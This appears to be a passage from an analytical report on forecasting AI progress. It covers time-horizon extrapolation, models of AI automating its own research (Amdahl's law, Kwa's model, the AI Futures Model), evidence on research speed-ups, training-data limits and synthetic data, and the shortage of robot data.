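The total never exceeds 10 × D, however large n becomes. If the first doubling takes four months, the horizon becomes infinite within 40 months, whatever its starting length. An AI with a one-second horizon would reach an infinite horizon as soon as an AI with a one-day horizon. titotal showed that drastic changes to the starting horizon had surprisingly little effect on the model's dates. This is a serious fault in a method meant to extrapolate from measured performance.

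He also found that the curve fitted METR's historical data poorly when extended backwards, and that a graph the forecasters had shared publicly did not show the curve their model used. In the second version, the code used an estimate instead of the curve the forecasters had fitted to the benchmark. More generally, titotal argued that many different curves can fit a handful of data points, so a detailed simulation gives a false impression of rigour.

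The AI Futures Project accepted some of these points and corrected the model, which moved its median about nine months later. It kept the superexponential option, mainly because of the argument that horizons must eventually become infinite, and disagreed with titotal about how much weight the model deserved. The errors it corrected were real but fairly small, since a tenfold increase in the required horizon also adds about nine months at the fastest doubling time. The larger problem remains, because the choice of curve is a judgement that can't yet be checked against the data. The later AI Futures Model still leaves this choice to its users.

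New measurements have not clearly favoured either side. The superexponential curve in *AI 2027* put the 80% horizon at 4 hours by the end of 2025. When tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, reported an 80% horizon of 25 minutes for GPT-5 that August, another forum user called it strong evidence against the curve and doubted that any model could close the eightfold gap within the year. None did, but Mythos Preview reached about 4 hours in early 2026, only a few months late. The curve then climbs steeply, reaching tasks lasting months by November 2026. Naam's comparison implies an 80% horizon of about nine hours at that time on METR's scale, well below the curve but still growing fast.

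## Modelling how AI speeds up its own development

A trend in compute or time horizons can continue only if researchers keep finding improvements. AI companies now use their own models for part of that research, which could change the pace of improvement. According to the *Technical primer* from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), AI agents write and run code, fix research infrastructure and carry out experiments, while people still set priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue.

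This creates a feedback loop. When AI does part of the research, algorithms improve faster, and so effective compute grows faster. The next AI is then more capable and can do more of the research. Because the growth rate depends on how capable AI already is, a modeller can't find the date by dividing the remaining gap by a fixed rate and has to simulate the path step by step.

### Amdahl's law

How much AI speeds up research depends mostly on the work it can't do. Suppose a project takes researchers 100 days, and AI takes over half of the work and finishes its share almost instantly. The researchers still need 50 days, so the project goes twice as fast. If AI takes over 99% of the work, one day of human work remains and the project goes 100 times as fast. This is Amdahl's law, which comes from computer engineering:

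speed-up = 1 / (1 − f)

Here f is the share of the work that AI automates, measured by the time people would have spent on it. Most of the gain comes when f is close to 1. Going from 0% to 50% automation doubles the speed, and so does going from 98% to 99%.

The formula assumes that AI's share of the work takes no time. If AI instead works ten times as fast as people, automating 99% of a project gives a speed-up of 1 / (0.01 + 0.99/10), or about 9x.

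It is also easy to overestimate f. Anthropic says its Claude models write 80% of its code, but research involves much more than coding. If coding took up 30% of researchers' time (an invented figure), automating 80% of it would make research only 1.3 times as fast. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review has become the constraint at Anthropic, which the company describes as a textbook example of Amdahl's law.

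### Kwa's eight-parameter model

Thomas Kwa's research note for METR, the source of the compute path used earlier, applies this law to AI research as a whole. He wanted something easier to understand than the AI Futures Model, which has 33 parameters. His has eight, and two equations:

S′ = (L / (1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(1 − β)

f = σ(v × (log(C × S) − log E_hac))

The first equation gives S′, the speed at which algorithms improve. The second gives the share of AI research and development that AI can automate. The function σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)) is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1, and the logarithms are natural.

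| Symbol | Meaning | Kwa's assumption |
|---|---|---|
| S | Efficiency of algorithms | Growing 5x a year in January 2026 |
| C | Compute | Growing 2.6x a year until 2029, then more slowly |
| L | Human research labour | Doubles yearly until 2029, then grows 10% a year |
| f | Share of tasks AI can automate | 25% to 50% in January 2026 |
| E_hac | Effective compute at which AI can automate half the tasks | Follows from f in January 2026 |
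| v | How quickly more effective compute turns into automation | 1/v between 1.5 and 4.2 |
| α | Return to research labour | 12% to 35% of the sum of α and ζ |
| ζ | Return to compute | α + ζ between 0.8 and 1 |
| β | How quickly further improvements get harder to find | 0.3 to 1 |

The term L / (1 − f) is Amdahl's law. People work only on the tasks AI can't do, so at 50% automation there are twice as many people on each of those tasks. The exponent α shrinks the benefit, because adding researchers brings diminishing returns and experiments still need chips. Better algorithms raise effective compute, C × S, which raises f in the second equation. The higher f is then used in the first equation.

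The exponent β makes improvements harder to find as algorithms get better, so a one-off boost to research speeds up progress only temporarily. If AI doubles research output once and nothing else changes, algorithms at first improve twice as fast. With β at the middle of its range, growth returns to its previous rate once S has risen about 2.9-fold.

The value of v determines how much effective compute has to grow to reach a given level of automation. Going from 37.5% automation, the middle of Kwa's range for January 2026, to 99% requires growth of 3.3 orders of magnitude at the fast end of his range for v, 6.3 at the middle value and 9.3 at the slow end.

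Kwa runs the model many times, drawing the parameters from their ranges. He gives the median date for more than 99% automation of AI R&D as late 2032 in his summary and mid-2032 later in the same note. The difference matters little, since he doesn't put much weight on the exact date.

Three of his assumptions are deliberately conservative: AI never automates all of the work, progress on one task can't make up for slowness on another, and the model leaves out superexponential growth in time horizons. Another assumption brings the date forward. The equation multiplies labour by compute, so enough compute can always make up for a shortage of researchers, whereas in the AI Futures Model it can do so only up to a limit.

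The loop has little effect on the date. With every parameter at the midpoint of its range, the equations reach 99% automation in about August 2032. If automation stopped adding to research output after January 2026, that date would move to spring 2033, about eight months later. Going from 37.5% to 99% automation multiplies human labour per task by 62, but with α at about 0.2 this raises research output only 2.4-fold, and most of the rise comes near the end. Constant growth at January 2026 rates would reach 99% in autumn 2031, sooner than the full model does, because in the full model diminishing returns and slower compute growth outweigh the loop.

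Under Kwa's assumptions, once f is close to 100%, progress cannot speed up without growth in staff or compute. That would require α × v to exceed β, but in his ranges α × v is at most 0.23 and β is at least 0.3. Most of his simulations still reach 300 to 3,000 times today's research output by 2035, helped by the growth in compute.

### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project's model, published in December 2025, uses the same formulas throughout, but different parts of the feedback loop matter at different times.

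The coding stage ends with the Automated Coder, which in the model is an AI that gets as much coding done as all of a company's human coders working without AI, while using no more than 5% of the company's compute. The modeller extrapolates METR's time horizons and guesses which horizon corresponds to replacing the coders. The simulation then adjusts the extrapolation for slower growth in compute and staff, for AI's help with research, and for the possibility that each doubling of the horizon is easier than the last.

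After that, progress depends mainly on research taste, which means skill at choosing research directions, picking experiments and learning from the results. This stage ends with a Superhuman AI Researcher, which matches the best human researcher's taste and makes human researchers obsolete. Some early evidence suggests that AI's taste is improving. According to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Anthropic compared its models with human researchers on decisions about AI research. Mythos Preview's choices beat the humans' 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for models released in 2025.

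Research taste matters so much because compute limits how many experiments a company can run. Suppose a company has enough chips for 100 experiments a month. If AI writes the code for 1,000, the company can still run only 100, so even faster coding would add almost nothing. An AI with better taste can pick the 100 most informative experiments, so the same chips produce more progress.

The group's earlier model, published with *AI 2027*, counted labour but left out experiment compute. It also missed diminishing returns, because it implicitly assumed that permanently doubling research speed would permanently double the growth rate of software efficiency. With median parameters and superexponential horizon growth, that model predicted the superhuman coder for January 2027, and the new one predicts it for December 2031. The AI Futures Project attributes about two years of the five-year delay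 to AI speeding up research less in the new model, partly because of diminishing returns, and about one year to experiment compute. Slower growth in compute and staff adds roughly another year, as do new estimates for other parameters.

In the self-improvement stage, AI does all the research and continues to improve until it approaches the limits of intelligence. To see whether progress would speed up or slow down, the modellers assume that only AI's research taste improves, while compute and coding ability stay fixed. In the median case, each doubling of AI's boost to research takes 20% longer than the one before, so progress slows down. In 38% of simulations, each doubling is faster than the last. Even the median case doesn't mean that progress stops, because compute would also be growing.

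Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, use a different method and get a more explosive result. They start with AI that has already replaced every researcher, with 30 copies of each working at 30 times human speed, and hold compute fixed. Progress speeds up if r, the return to software research, is above 1. Their range for r is 0.4 to 3.6, with a median of 1.2. They put the chance of more than three years' progress in less than a year at about 60%, and of more than ten years' progress at about 20%. But they call the model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and have little faith in the specific numbers. Two careful attempts disagree about whether fully automated research would speed up or slow down without more compute, which is a good reason to trust any model's forecasts less for the period after full automation than for the period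 before it.

### What the models say and what their authors expect

The table separates the models' medians from their authors' final judgements at the time.

| Forecaster | Milestone | Median from the model | Final median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eli Lifland | Automated Coder | Late 2030 | Mid-2032 |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | Automated Coder | About 2029 | About 2029 |
| Thomas Kwa | More than 99% of AI R&D automated | Mid- or late 2032 | None given |

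Lifland and Kokotajlo used the same model with different parameter values, and both changed their dates during 2026. In December 2025, Lifland gave a 10% chance that the Automated Coder would arrive by mid-2027. Kokotajlo felt that the model's date was too late, but he thought his intuition was probably wrong. He kept the median and widened the range on both sides, leaving a 6% chance that AGI would still not exist in 2050. Kwa's milestone is broader than the other two because it covers all AI R&D, including the choice of experiments, so his later date doesn't mean he is more pessimistic about coding.

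Lifland objected that Kwa's model seems to give an implausibly high probability of 99% automation before 2040. Kwa agreed that his overall view is more uncertain than the model, although he wrote in his note for METR that any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress hits a wall or someone deliberately slows it. Lifland's objection seems right, because every simulation uses the same S-shaped curve and the same compute path, so the spread of dates doesn't reflect the possibility that either is wrong.

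They also disagree about what to measure. Kwa thinks time horizons are too poorly defined to anchor a forecast, and the AI Futures Model's dates are very sensitive to how horizons grow. He would rather use uplift, which is how much more work people get done with AI than without it. Kokotajlo also says he would prefer to extrapolate coding uplift if good data existed. Lifland doubted that using uplift would narrow the range much, because there was so little evidence about current uplift or its trend.

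An example from their exchange supports Lifland. Kwa took an uplift estimate of 1.6x for the start of 2026 from the AI Futures Project's website. By Amdahl's law, that means 37.5% automation. If automation was no more than 20% a year earlier, continuing along the S-curve at that pace would bring it to 99% by late 2031. Lifland then corrected the estimate to 1.8x, and by the same arithmetic that small change moves the date 20 months earlier, to early 2030. They agreed that uplift could plausibly become the better anchor by the end of 2026, once researchers had measured it properly.

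### How strong the loop is now

Anthropic has a threshold for AI speeding up its own development. Rodriguez describes it as the point where AI lets the company make two years of research progress in one. In August 2026, Anthropic said AI had made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026).

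In September, Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI R&D Claude does. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes how Anthropic collected about 15,000 research tasks from its July records and grouped them into 542 categories at several levels of detail. Claude then investigated how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated it on a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy. By August, Claude "led" 26% of the work, meaning it did most of each task under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. It did none of the work fully autonomously.

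The 26% figure is an unreliable estimate of f. People still spend time supervising the work it counts, which would make the true f lower, but AI also does part of the other 74%, which would make it higher. The index also relies on one Claude model's ratings of another's work. The rise since February is more informative than the level, if Anthropic measured both months the same way.

METR's November estimate of a 1.9x acceleration at Anthropic is newer and more direct. METR attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI, so AI alone accounts for a speed-up of about 1.7x. That is below Anthropic's threshold and so does not contradict the company's August statement, but METR's uncertainty extends well past 2x and its data run two months later.

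Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, notes that Anthropic commissioned the report, which came out shortly before the company's stock market launch at a hoped-for valuation of $1.4 trillion. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepts that redacting so much of the evidence makes METR's work harder to check. But he says that revealing what drives the speed-up would hurt the company commercially and show others how to go faster. Outsiders can reasonably give more weight to the 1.9x figure, which comes from benchmark scores, than to the 80%.

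The Indian Express reports that staff who used Anthropic's best internal model told METR it made them about 12 times as productive on average, double what they had reported a few months earlier with Mythos 5. Self-reports like these are weak evidence, and METR had already warned in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, a critique of an earlier Anthropic risk report, that such surveys rarely produce well-calibrated answers.

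Even so, the models predict a large gap between staff productivity and overall progress. Linch (2026), in *AI is already massively speeding up AI research*, argues that AI help speeds up only research and doesn't directly supply more chips or data, so doubling overall progress takes far more than doubling research speed. Davidson and Houlden assume that compute and software each account for half of recent progress. If compute's half continued at its old pace, software progress would have to be 2.8 times as fast for overall progress to be 1.9 times as fast.

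In Kwa's equation, a 12-fold gain in labour produces 2.8 times the software progress only if α is about 0.4, slightly above the top of his range. If staff overestimated their gains, α would have to be even higher. This rough comparison suggests that the feedback loop may already be stronger than in his model.

Other evidence shows how much AI companies use AI for research, which is easier to measure than how much the AI helps. Willison (2026) reproduces an OpenAI chart in which the median researcher's spending on coding agents rose from almost nothing in February 2026 to about $600 a day in late August. OpenAI presumably finds the agents useful, but the chart doesn't show how much sooner its next model will arrive.

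AI agents working alone have been less impressive in a METR test based on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. The contest's 82 improvements have made training 33 times faster. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, METR estimates that each further 1% gain in speed takes about 16 hours of human work, or $2,500. METR gave six AI models the already highly optimised program and up to $10,000 each, and the agents have made only small contributions so far. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an agent to a robot that helps to pick apples but reaches only the low branches. Such an agent could produce a quick burst of improvements and then very little.

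### Whether the loop can sustain itself

AI can speed up research without setting off an acceleration that continues by itself. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* gives a condition for acceleration to continue with no growth in human labour or compute:

(return to research) × (response of research effort to AI capability) × (response of AI capability to algorithms) > 1

The economists set the return to research at 1 because algorithmic efficiency and the inputs to research have both roughly tripled each year. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), Epoch AI's combined score from many benchmarks, and estimate the last factor at 6.5. The middle factor therefore has to exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means each extra ECI point has to raise research effort by more than about 15%.

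The economists compare this with the period since Anthropic launched its coding agent in February 2025, during which its best public models gained 16 ECI points. Anthropic staff reported a fourfold productivity gain from AI in early 2026. That works out to about 9% per point, a little over half of what the condition requires. The economists think the fourfold figure is probably an overestimate, but they also think the gain per point has been rising.

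The later self-reports could change this result. If productivity doubled between Mythos 5 and the newest internal model, and the new model scored no more than about five points higher, productivity rose by at least 15% per point. But research effort includes experiment compute as well as staff productivity. In a note for METR (2026), two of the economists call the calibration very loose and say they can't rule out an extended, rapid acceleration.

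*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) defines a reproduction number for AI research, much like the one for an epidemic. It compares the strength of the feedback with how quickly further progress gets harder. When the number is above 1, each improvement leads to larger ones in later generations. Observed speed doesn't show whether the number is above 1, because it can pass 1 before anyone sees an acceleration, and progress can be fast for other reasons while it is below 1. A speed-up of 1.9x is therefore compatible with a number above or below 1.

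An acceleration could also start and then stall. Suppose training a model involves two steps that cost the same, and AI learns to improve only one of them. Even if that step becomes free, the total cost only halves. Some improvements also have limits. Software that uses half of a chip's theoretical capacity can become at most twice as fast, no matter how good the AI rewriting it is.

Parity dates also depend on which abilities the loop improves. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* separates the narrow abilities that help with AI research from the broad ones that matter to the rest of the economy. Only the narrow ones have to improve for the loop to continue, and a computer can quickly test most of them, such as optimising code. The loop could therefore bring parity much sooner in software engineering but do little to speed it up in writing legal memos or doing laundry, if progress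 on those tasks depends on data that faster algorithms don't supply.

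## Adding data limits and synthetic data

A developer with ten times as many chips also needs more text to train on, and most forecasting models assume that enough text will be available. That assumption was safe while the web held far more text than anyone could use, but it is less safe in 2026. Data limits matter less for programming than for legal or management work, because a machine can check programming answers, which makes it much easier for developers to turn compute into new training data.

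### What more compute buys when data is fixed

The scaling law behind the Direct Approach has separate terms for model size and data. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, refitted it and got

L = 1.82 + 482 / N^0.348 + 2,085 / D^0.366

As before, L is the model's error, N its number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. If the developer runs out of text, D stops growing. The developer can then use more compute to train a larger model, but the last term stays the same.

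At 20 tokens per parameter, a training run on 400 trillion tokens, roughly all the usable public text by the estimate in the next subsection, needs about 5 × 10^28 FLOP. The table applies the formula to larger runs (the figures are our own calculations).

| Compute, relative to that run | Reducible error left if data grows too | Reducible error left if data is fixed | Compute that would do as well if data grew too |
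|---|---|---|---|
| 10x | 66% | 70% | 7x |
| 100x | 44% | 56% | 25x |
| 1,000x | 29% | 50% | 47x |
| Unlimited | 0% | 45% | 84x |

After the text runs out, the first tenfold increase in compute helps almost as much as it would with fresh text. But no amount of extra compute on a fixed stock of text can help more than an 84-fold increase (1.9 orders of magnitude) would with fresh text.

The real cap may be lower. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, trained models of 72 million to 1.4 billion parameters on small fixed datasets. The formula predicts that scarce data harms a large model's performance no more than a small one's, but in their experiments the harm grew with model size. A bigger model therefore makes up for less missing text than the table suggests. The table also extrapolates far beyond the largest dataset used to fit the formula, which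 had 500 billion tokens, 800 times fewer than the run above. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) reports that the formula becomes less accurate as the gap in compute between the fitted and predicted runs widens.

### The stock of public text

Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2022) made the best-known estimate of the stock in *Will we run out of data?*, which they later updated with figures for 2024. They estimated that the indexed web, the part that search engines cover, holds about 510 trillion tokens, with a 95% interval of 130 to 2,100 trillion. They assumed that 10% to 40% of this was good enough to train on and that developers could use it several times, which gave an effective stock of about 400 trillion tokens.

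The datasets for leading language models had been growing 2.4x a year. Villalobos and colleagues combined that trend with a projection of compute and forecast that a single training run would use the whole stock between 2026 and 2032, with a median of 2028. The date would come about a year earlier if developers trained smaller models on extra text to make them cheaper to run. Training on private messages and social media posts could delay it by about a year and a half, but would seriously violate users' privacy.

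The median still looks reasonable. Grok 4, the largest training run of known size, used about a hundredth of the 5 × 10^28 FLOP at which the text runs out. From mid-2025, training compute would reach that level in mid-2028 if it grew 5x a year, or in spring 2030 at Kwa's 2.6x. The text would last longer if developers spent much of that compute on reinforcement learning, which doesn't use up web text in the same way.

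New writing will not ease the data limit much. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) cites estimates that web text grows by 3% a year, while the compute used to train on it grows fourfold each year. According to *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026), the volume of available web text is levelling off, and developers have turned from collecting more of it to filtering and rewriting what they have.

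A single date for when public text will run out also leaves out large differences between subjects. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) lists high-quality code, mathematics and medical text among the areas where data is already acutely scarce. A modeller forecasting parity in one profession needs to know when the text relevant to that profession will run out, which could be years before web text as a whole does.

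### Training on the same text again

The cheapest response to a shortage is to train on the same text more than once. Each pass through the data is an epoch. In Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, the evidence comes from more than 400 models with up to 9 billion parameters. One of the largest, trained for four epochs on 44 billion tokens, ended with an error only 0.5% higher than a model that saw 178 billion different tokens once. They summarised the results in a formula for effective data:

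D′ = U + U × R* × (1 − e^(−R / R*))

U is the number of unique tokens, R is the number of repetitions after the first pass, and R* measures how quickly repetition loses its value. With the paper's estimate of R* ≈ 15, four epochs are worth 3.7 times the original data, 16 epochs are worth 10.5 times, and unlimited repetition is worth 16 times.

Later experiments showed that this was too generous. In 2025, Kim and colleagues found that error started to rise after too many epochs because the model was memorising its training text. Muennighoff and colleagues had seen this too, but left most such runs out of their fit. In *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026) add a penalty for memorising and conclude that, past a certain point, developers should use compute for a larger model instead of more repetition.

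The value of repetition also seems to fall as models grow. In *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026) let R* depend on model size and the amount of data. At 20 tokens per parameter, their fitted constants give an R* of about 4 for a model with 600 million parameters, the largest they trained. The same formula gives 0.6 for a model with 70 billion parameters, so unlimited repetition would add the equivalent of only 60% more original data. Because this extrapolates more than a hundredfold in model size, the decline in R* is better supported than the estimate of 0.6.

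Better training methods, however, can reduce the amount of data a model needs. Kim and colleagues found that a much stronger penalty on large parameter values limits memorising, and that averaging the predictions of several separately trained models helps further. They estimate that, with 200 million tokens and unlimited compute, the combination needs 5.17 times less data than the standard method. They also trained an existing model further on mathematical text, and got better results from 4 billion tokens with these methods than from 73 billion without them. For a profession with little written material, improvements like these could matter more than the size of the web.

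### Text that models rewrite

Synthetic data can add to the stock of training data instead of reusing it. The simplest kind is rephrased text, where a language model rewrites a web page as, for example, an encyclopedia article or a list of questions and answers.

Rephrased text works best when mixed with ordinary web text. Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, trained over 1,000 models with up to 3 billion parameters. With large datasets, models trained on one-third rephrased text and two-thirds web text reached the same error 5 to 10 times faster than models trained on web text alone. Training on rephrased text alone was no faster than training on web text, and training on generated textbooks alone was worse.

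Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2026), in *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs*, measured how far rewriting stretches a small stock of data, which is a separate question from how much it speeds up training. They used only 200 million tokens of web text and had a larger model rewrite each document up to 32 times. At 32 versions, rewriting helped as much as adding 48% more real data, and the gain had almost stopped growing. There were then about 18 rewritten tokens for every real one, so an average rewritten token was worth roughly a fortieth of a real one. A different method, which inserts explanations between the parts of a document to make one long text, helped as much as adding 80% more real data and showed less sign of levelling off.

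Researchers disagree about whether rewriting training text still helps large models. The formula from Qin and colleagues predicts that it stops helping at around 7 billion parameters. Roberts, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) dispute this in *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints*. When they trained a 22-billion-parameter model on data that was 32% rewritten text, its average error on 16 kinds of text was 7% lower than with natural text alone.

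That result doesn't settle the dispute. A third of the average improvement came from a single kind of text, computer code, and the model that did the rewriting had been trained on much more code than the natural training text contained, so its rewrites may have given the new model information that the natural text lacked. Natural text was also plentiful in this experiment, whereas the prediction is about what happens when it is scarce.

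A second experiment by Roberts and colleagues is more relevant to a data shortage. They limited the data to 5 billion tokens. The rewriting model was the same size as the final model and learned from the same text, apart from a small set of examples that taught it how to rewrite. Mixtures with rewritten text still beat the best run on natural text alone at every size up to 3 billion parameters. For the largest model, the best share of rewritten text rose from 13% to 71% as compute increased eightfold. So, at least in small models, adding rewritten text gets more out of limited data than repetition alone.

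### Model collapse

Training on model output can also cause model collapse. According to Villalobos and colleagues, Shumailov and colleagues showed in 2023 that a series of models, each trained on the output of the one before, can gradually lose information about the original human text and produce more uniform, less realistic writing.

Training models on synthetic data can erase rare topics, even if every model perfectly reproduces the frequencies in its training data. Suppose one document in 1,000 mentions a rare disease, and each new model learns only from 1,000 documents written by the previous one. There is a 37% chance that the first batch never mentions the disease, in which case no later model can learn about it. The chance that all mentions have disappeared rises to 84% after ten rounds.

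If the developer keeps the original documents in every training set, the disease can't disappear. Gerstgrasser and colleagues made this reply in 2024, and Villalobos and colleagues cite their work as one of several studies in which mixing human and synthetic text reduced the problem. Kang and colleagues' results fit this explanation, although they tested only one round of training on model output. They saw no deterioration with rephrased text, which stays close to a real document, but mixtures containing invented textbooks showed the pattern predicted by theories of collapse.

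Model collapse is a weak reason to expect progress to stop, because developers have no reason to throw away their human text. Diminishing returns are a better reason to expect it to slow. Villalobos and colleagues note that OpenAI's models alone were reportedly producing 100 billion words a day by 2024, or nearly as many in a year as all the high-quality text in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Developers can easily generate more text, but it is hard to get text that teaches a model something new.

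### Answers that a machine can check

The second kind of synthetic data comes from a model trying a problem many times and keeping only the attempts that succeed, which can produce something new. To identify the successful attempts, the developer needs a verifier, such as tests for a program or software that checks mathematical proofs. Villalobos and colleagues point to AlphaZero, which learned board games by playing against itself, and AlphaGeometry, which learned geometry purely from synthetic problems.

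A model that solves a type of programming problem 2% of the time needs an average of 50 attempts for each correct solution. If the model has 100 billion parameters and writes 10,000 tokens per attempt, 50 attempts take about 10^17 FLOP, which costs 20 cents at the 5 × 10^17 operations per dollar assumed earlier. Checking adds little because a computer runs the tests. If the model wrote legal memos with the same success rate, and a lawyer took half an hour to judge each one, each good memo would take 25 hours of the lawyer's time.

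The verifier also has to be accurate. If it wrongly accepts 1% of the failed programs, about one in three accepted solutions is wrong, because failures outnumber successes by 49 to 1. If it accepts 10% of the failures, five in six are wrong. Tests for code can miss security holes or poor design, so even in software some kinds of skill take more compute to gain than others.

The third kind of synthetic data comes from practice environments for reinforcement learning. An environment gives the model a task, some tools and a way of scoring the result. The model generates its own experience, but people (or other models) still have to build the environments.

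Training an agent on long projects takes more compute for each score it learns from. If the agent uses a million tokens on a task that would take a person an hour, and its use grows in proportion to the task's length, a month-long project of 167 working hours takes 167 million tokens. The same compute then yields 1/167 as many scores as it would on hour-long tasks. Some results also take years to arrive. Nobody knows how well a business strategy will work on the day it is written, and a model that grades it then may reward whatever sounds convincing.

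Reinforcement learning has also grown at a rate that can't last long. The AI Futures Project's Daniel Kokotajlo suspects that AI progress sped up after 2024 because companies rapidly increased their spending on reinforcement learning from a small base. If reinforcement learning starts at 5% of training compute and grows 10x a year while the total grows 4x, it reaches half of the total in two and a half years. After that, it can't grow much faster than the total.

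His own forecasts depend heavily on this. Assuming exponential growth in time horizons, his version of the AI Futures Model put the Automated Coder in 2030 if horizons kept doubling about every four months, as they had since 2024, and in 2034 if they followed the longer-run trend. But he thinks a slowdown might not delay automation, because systems like today's could plausibly automate almost all AI research if they were trained in far more varied environments with much longer tasks.

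### Three ways to model data

A modeller can represent data as a cap, an exchange rate or a delay. Each suits different kinds of work, and one forecast can use all three.

The cap, which suits general text, limits the value of a fixed stock of data however much compute the developer has. In the central case from earlier, where effective compute grows 9.1x a year, a gain of three orders of magnitude takes 3.1 years. If public text runs out after one year, compute follows the fixed-data column of the table and algorithms keep improving at 3.5x a year, the wait grows by only about six weeks. For a gain of six orders of magnitude, it grows from 6.3 years to 7.3. A shortage of general text therefore adds little delay to close milestones and more to distant ones. Both delays would be longer if better algorithms also needed fresh data.

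For work that a machine can check, a forecast can treat compute as convertible into training data at an exchange rate. The compute a developer uses to make data is then unavailable for training. Using half of it for data cuts training compute by 0.3 orders of magnitude, which delays the parity date by about four months in the central case. Using nine-tenths delays it by only about a year. This is a one-time delay unless the compute needed to make useful data keeps rising.

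Rewriting text takes little extra compute by this measure. Roberts and colleagues estimate that rewriting a token takes four operations per parameter of the rewriting model, while training on it takes six per parameter of the new model. At those rates, a rewriting model with 1.7 billion parameters can produce a third of the training text for a model with 22 billion while adding less than 2% to the training compute. If the two models are the same size and 71% of the text is rewritten, the increase is 47%. But the previous experiments suggest that each extra token adds less value than the last, so a modeller should let the exchange rate get worse as the developer adds more tokens.

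A separate delay for each kind of work makes sense when people have to supply or judge the data. Suppose AI needs 100,000 marked assignments from a profession, and 2,000 experts each work on them for 1,500 hours a year. They finish in two months if each assignment takes five hours to set and mark, but need 5.6 years if each is a month-long project. Data collection can continue while compute grows, so the modeller takes the longer of the two times instead of adding them. In the central case, month-long projects therefore delay parity by two and a half years, from 3.1 years to 5.6.

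All the figures in that example are invented, and the number of assignments is the hardest to estimate. Spending more money can shorten the wait if there are enough experts to hire, but it helps less with general text. Villalobos and colleagues calculate that 10 million people typing eight hours a day would produce 70 trillion words a year, at a cost of hundreds of billions of dollars.

### What published models assume

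Few published models do any of this. Epoch AI's forecast based on the Direct Approach combines a compute requirement with projections of algorithms, investment and hardware. Its scaling law includes a term for data, but the forecast sets no limit on the data available. At 20 tokens per parameter, a requirement of 10^32 FLOP implies about 18 quadrillion tokens, or 45 times the effective stock. If better algorithms cut the necessary compute a thousandfold, the training run needs only 1.4 times the stock. The forecast therefore depends on algorithms saving data as well as compute, but it doesn't test this assumption. GATE also leaves out data.

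In the AI Futures Model, data keeps pace with algorithms, so once AI starts to speed up research, progress in data speeds up too, even if the data has to come from people. This assumption is reasonable for code, since AI can write problems, solve them and run the tests. It is weaker for legal memos that lawyers have to mark, because faster AI research doesn't make the lawyers mark any faster.

Eli Lifland adjusted from the model's late 2030 to mid-2032 partly to correct for this, but he didn't say how much of the year and a half was for data. He wrote that data could be more or less of a limit than the model assumes, and guessed that modelling it would lengthen timelines "a bit", at least where developers can't fully rely on synthetic data.

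A modeller shouldn't treat Lifland's whole adjustment as an estimate of the delay from data, or apply it unchanged to other kinds of work. He was forecasting an AI coder, and coding is the work where compute can most easily be used to generate data. In law or management, where people have to judge the results and projects can last for months, the delay from data alone could easily be longer than his whole adjustment.

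## Adding embodiment: robot data, reliability and manufacture

Physical work adds three delays to a forecast: collecting robot data, making robots reliable in homes and other places they have never entered, and manufacturing them. A developer who needs more legal memos for training can pay lawyers to write them, but there are hardly any recordings of robots changing beds. More chips would shorten each delay by a different amount, so a modeller should estimate the three separately.

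### The robot data gap

The best-known estimate of the shortage comes from *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year “Data Gap” in Robotics*, by the Berkeley roboticist Ken Goldberg (2025). He calculates that a person would need about 100,000 years to read and view the text and images used to train a large vision-language model. The largest robot dataset he knew of held about one year of recordings. Robots have to learn from video matched with the commands that moved their motors, and web pages don't contain those commands. Companies mostly record this data by teleoperation, in which a person repeatedly steers a robot by remote control through a task such as folding a towel.

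Goldberg concludes that a general-purpose robot would be 100,000 years away at current rates of data collection, assuming collection never speeds up. A factor of 100,000 is 16.6 doublings, so the largest dataset would close the gap in 16.6 years (early 2042) if it doubles every year, or in 8.3 years (around the end of 2033) if it doubles every six months.

Newer datasets are already much larger. *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction*, a November 2025 post by the robotics start-up Generalist AI, reports 270,000 hours of data, or about 31 years. By April 2026, when it released its next model, GEN-1, the company had more than 500,000 hours, or 57 years. Reaching 100,000 years from there would take another 10.8 doublings.

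Those two figures fit steady collection as well as they fit a doubling every six months. In November the company was adding about 10,000 hours a week, and five months at slightly more than that rate would account for the whole increase. If the rate stays constant, the next doubling will take almost a year and the one after it nearly two. A modeller who assumes exponential growth needs a reason to expect the company, or its rivals, to keep hiring more people to collect data.

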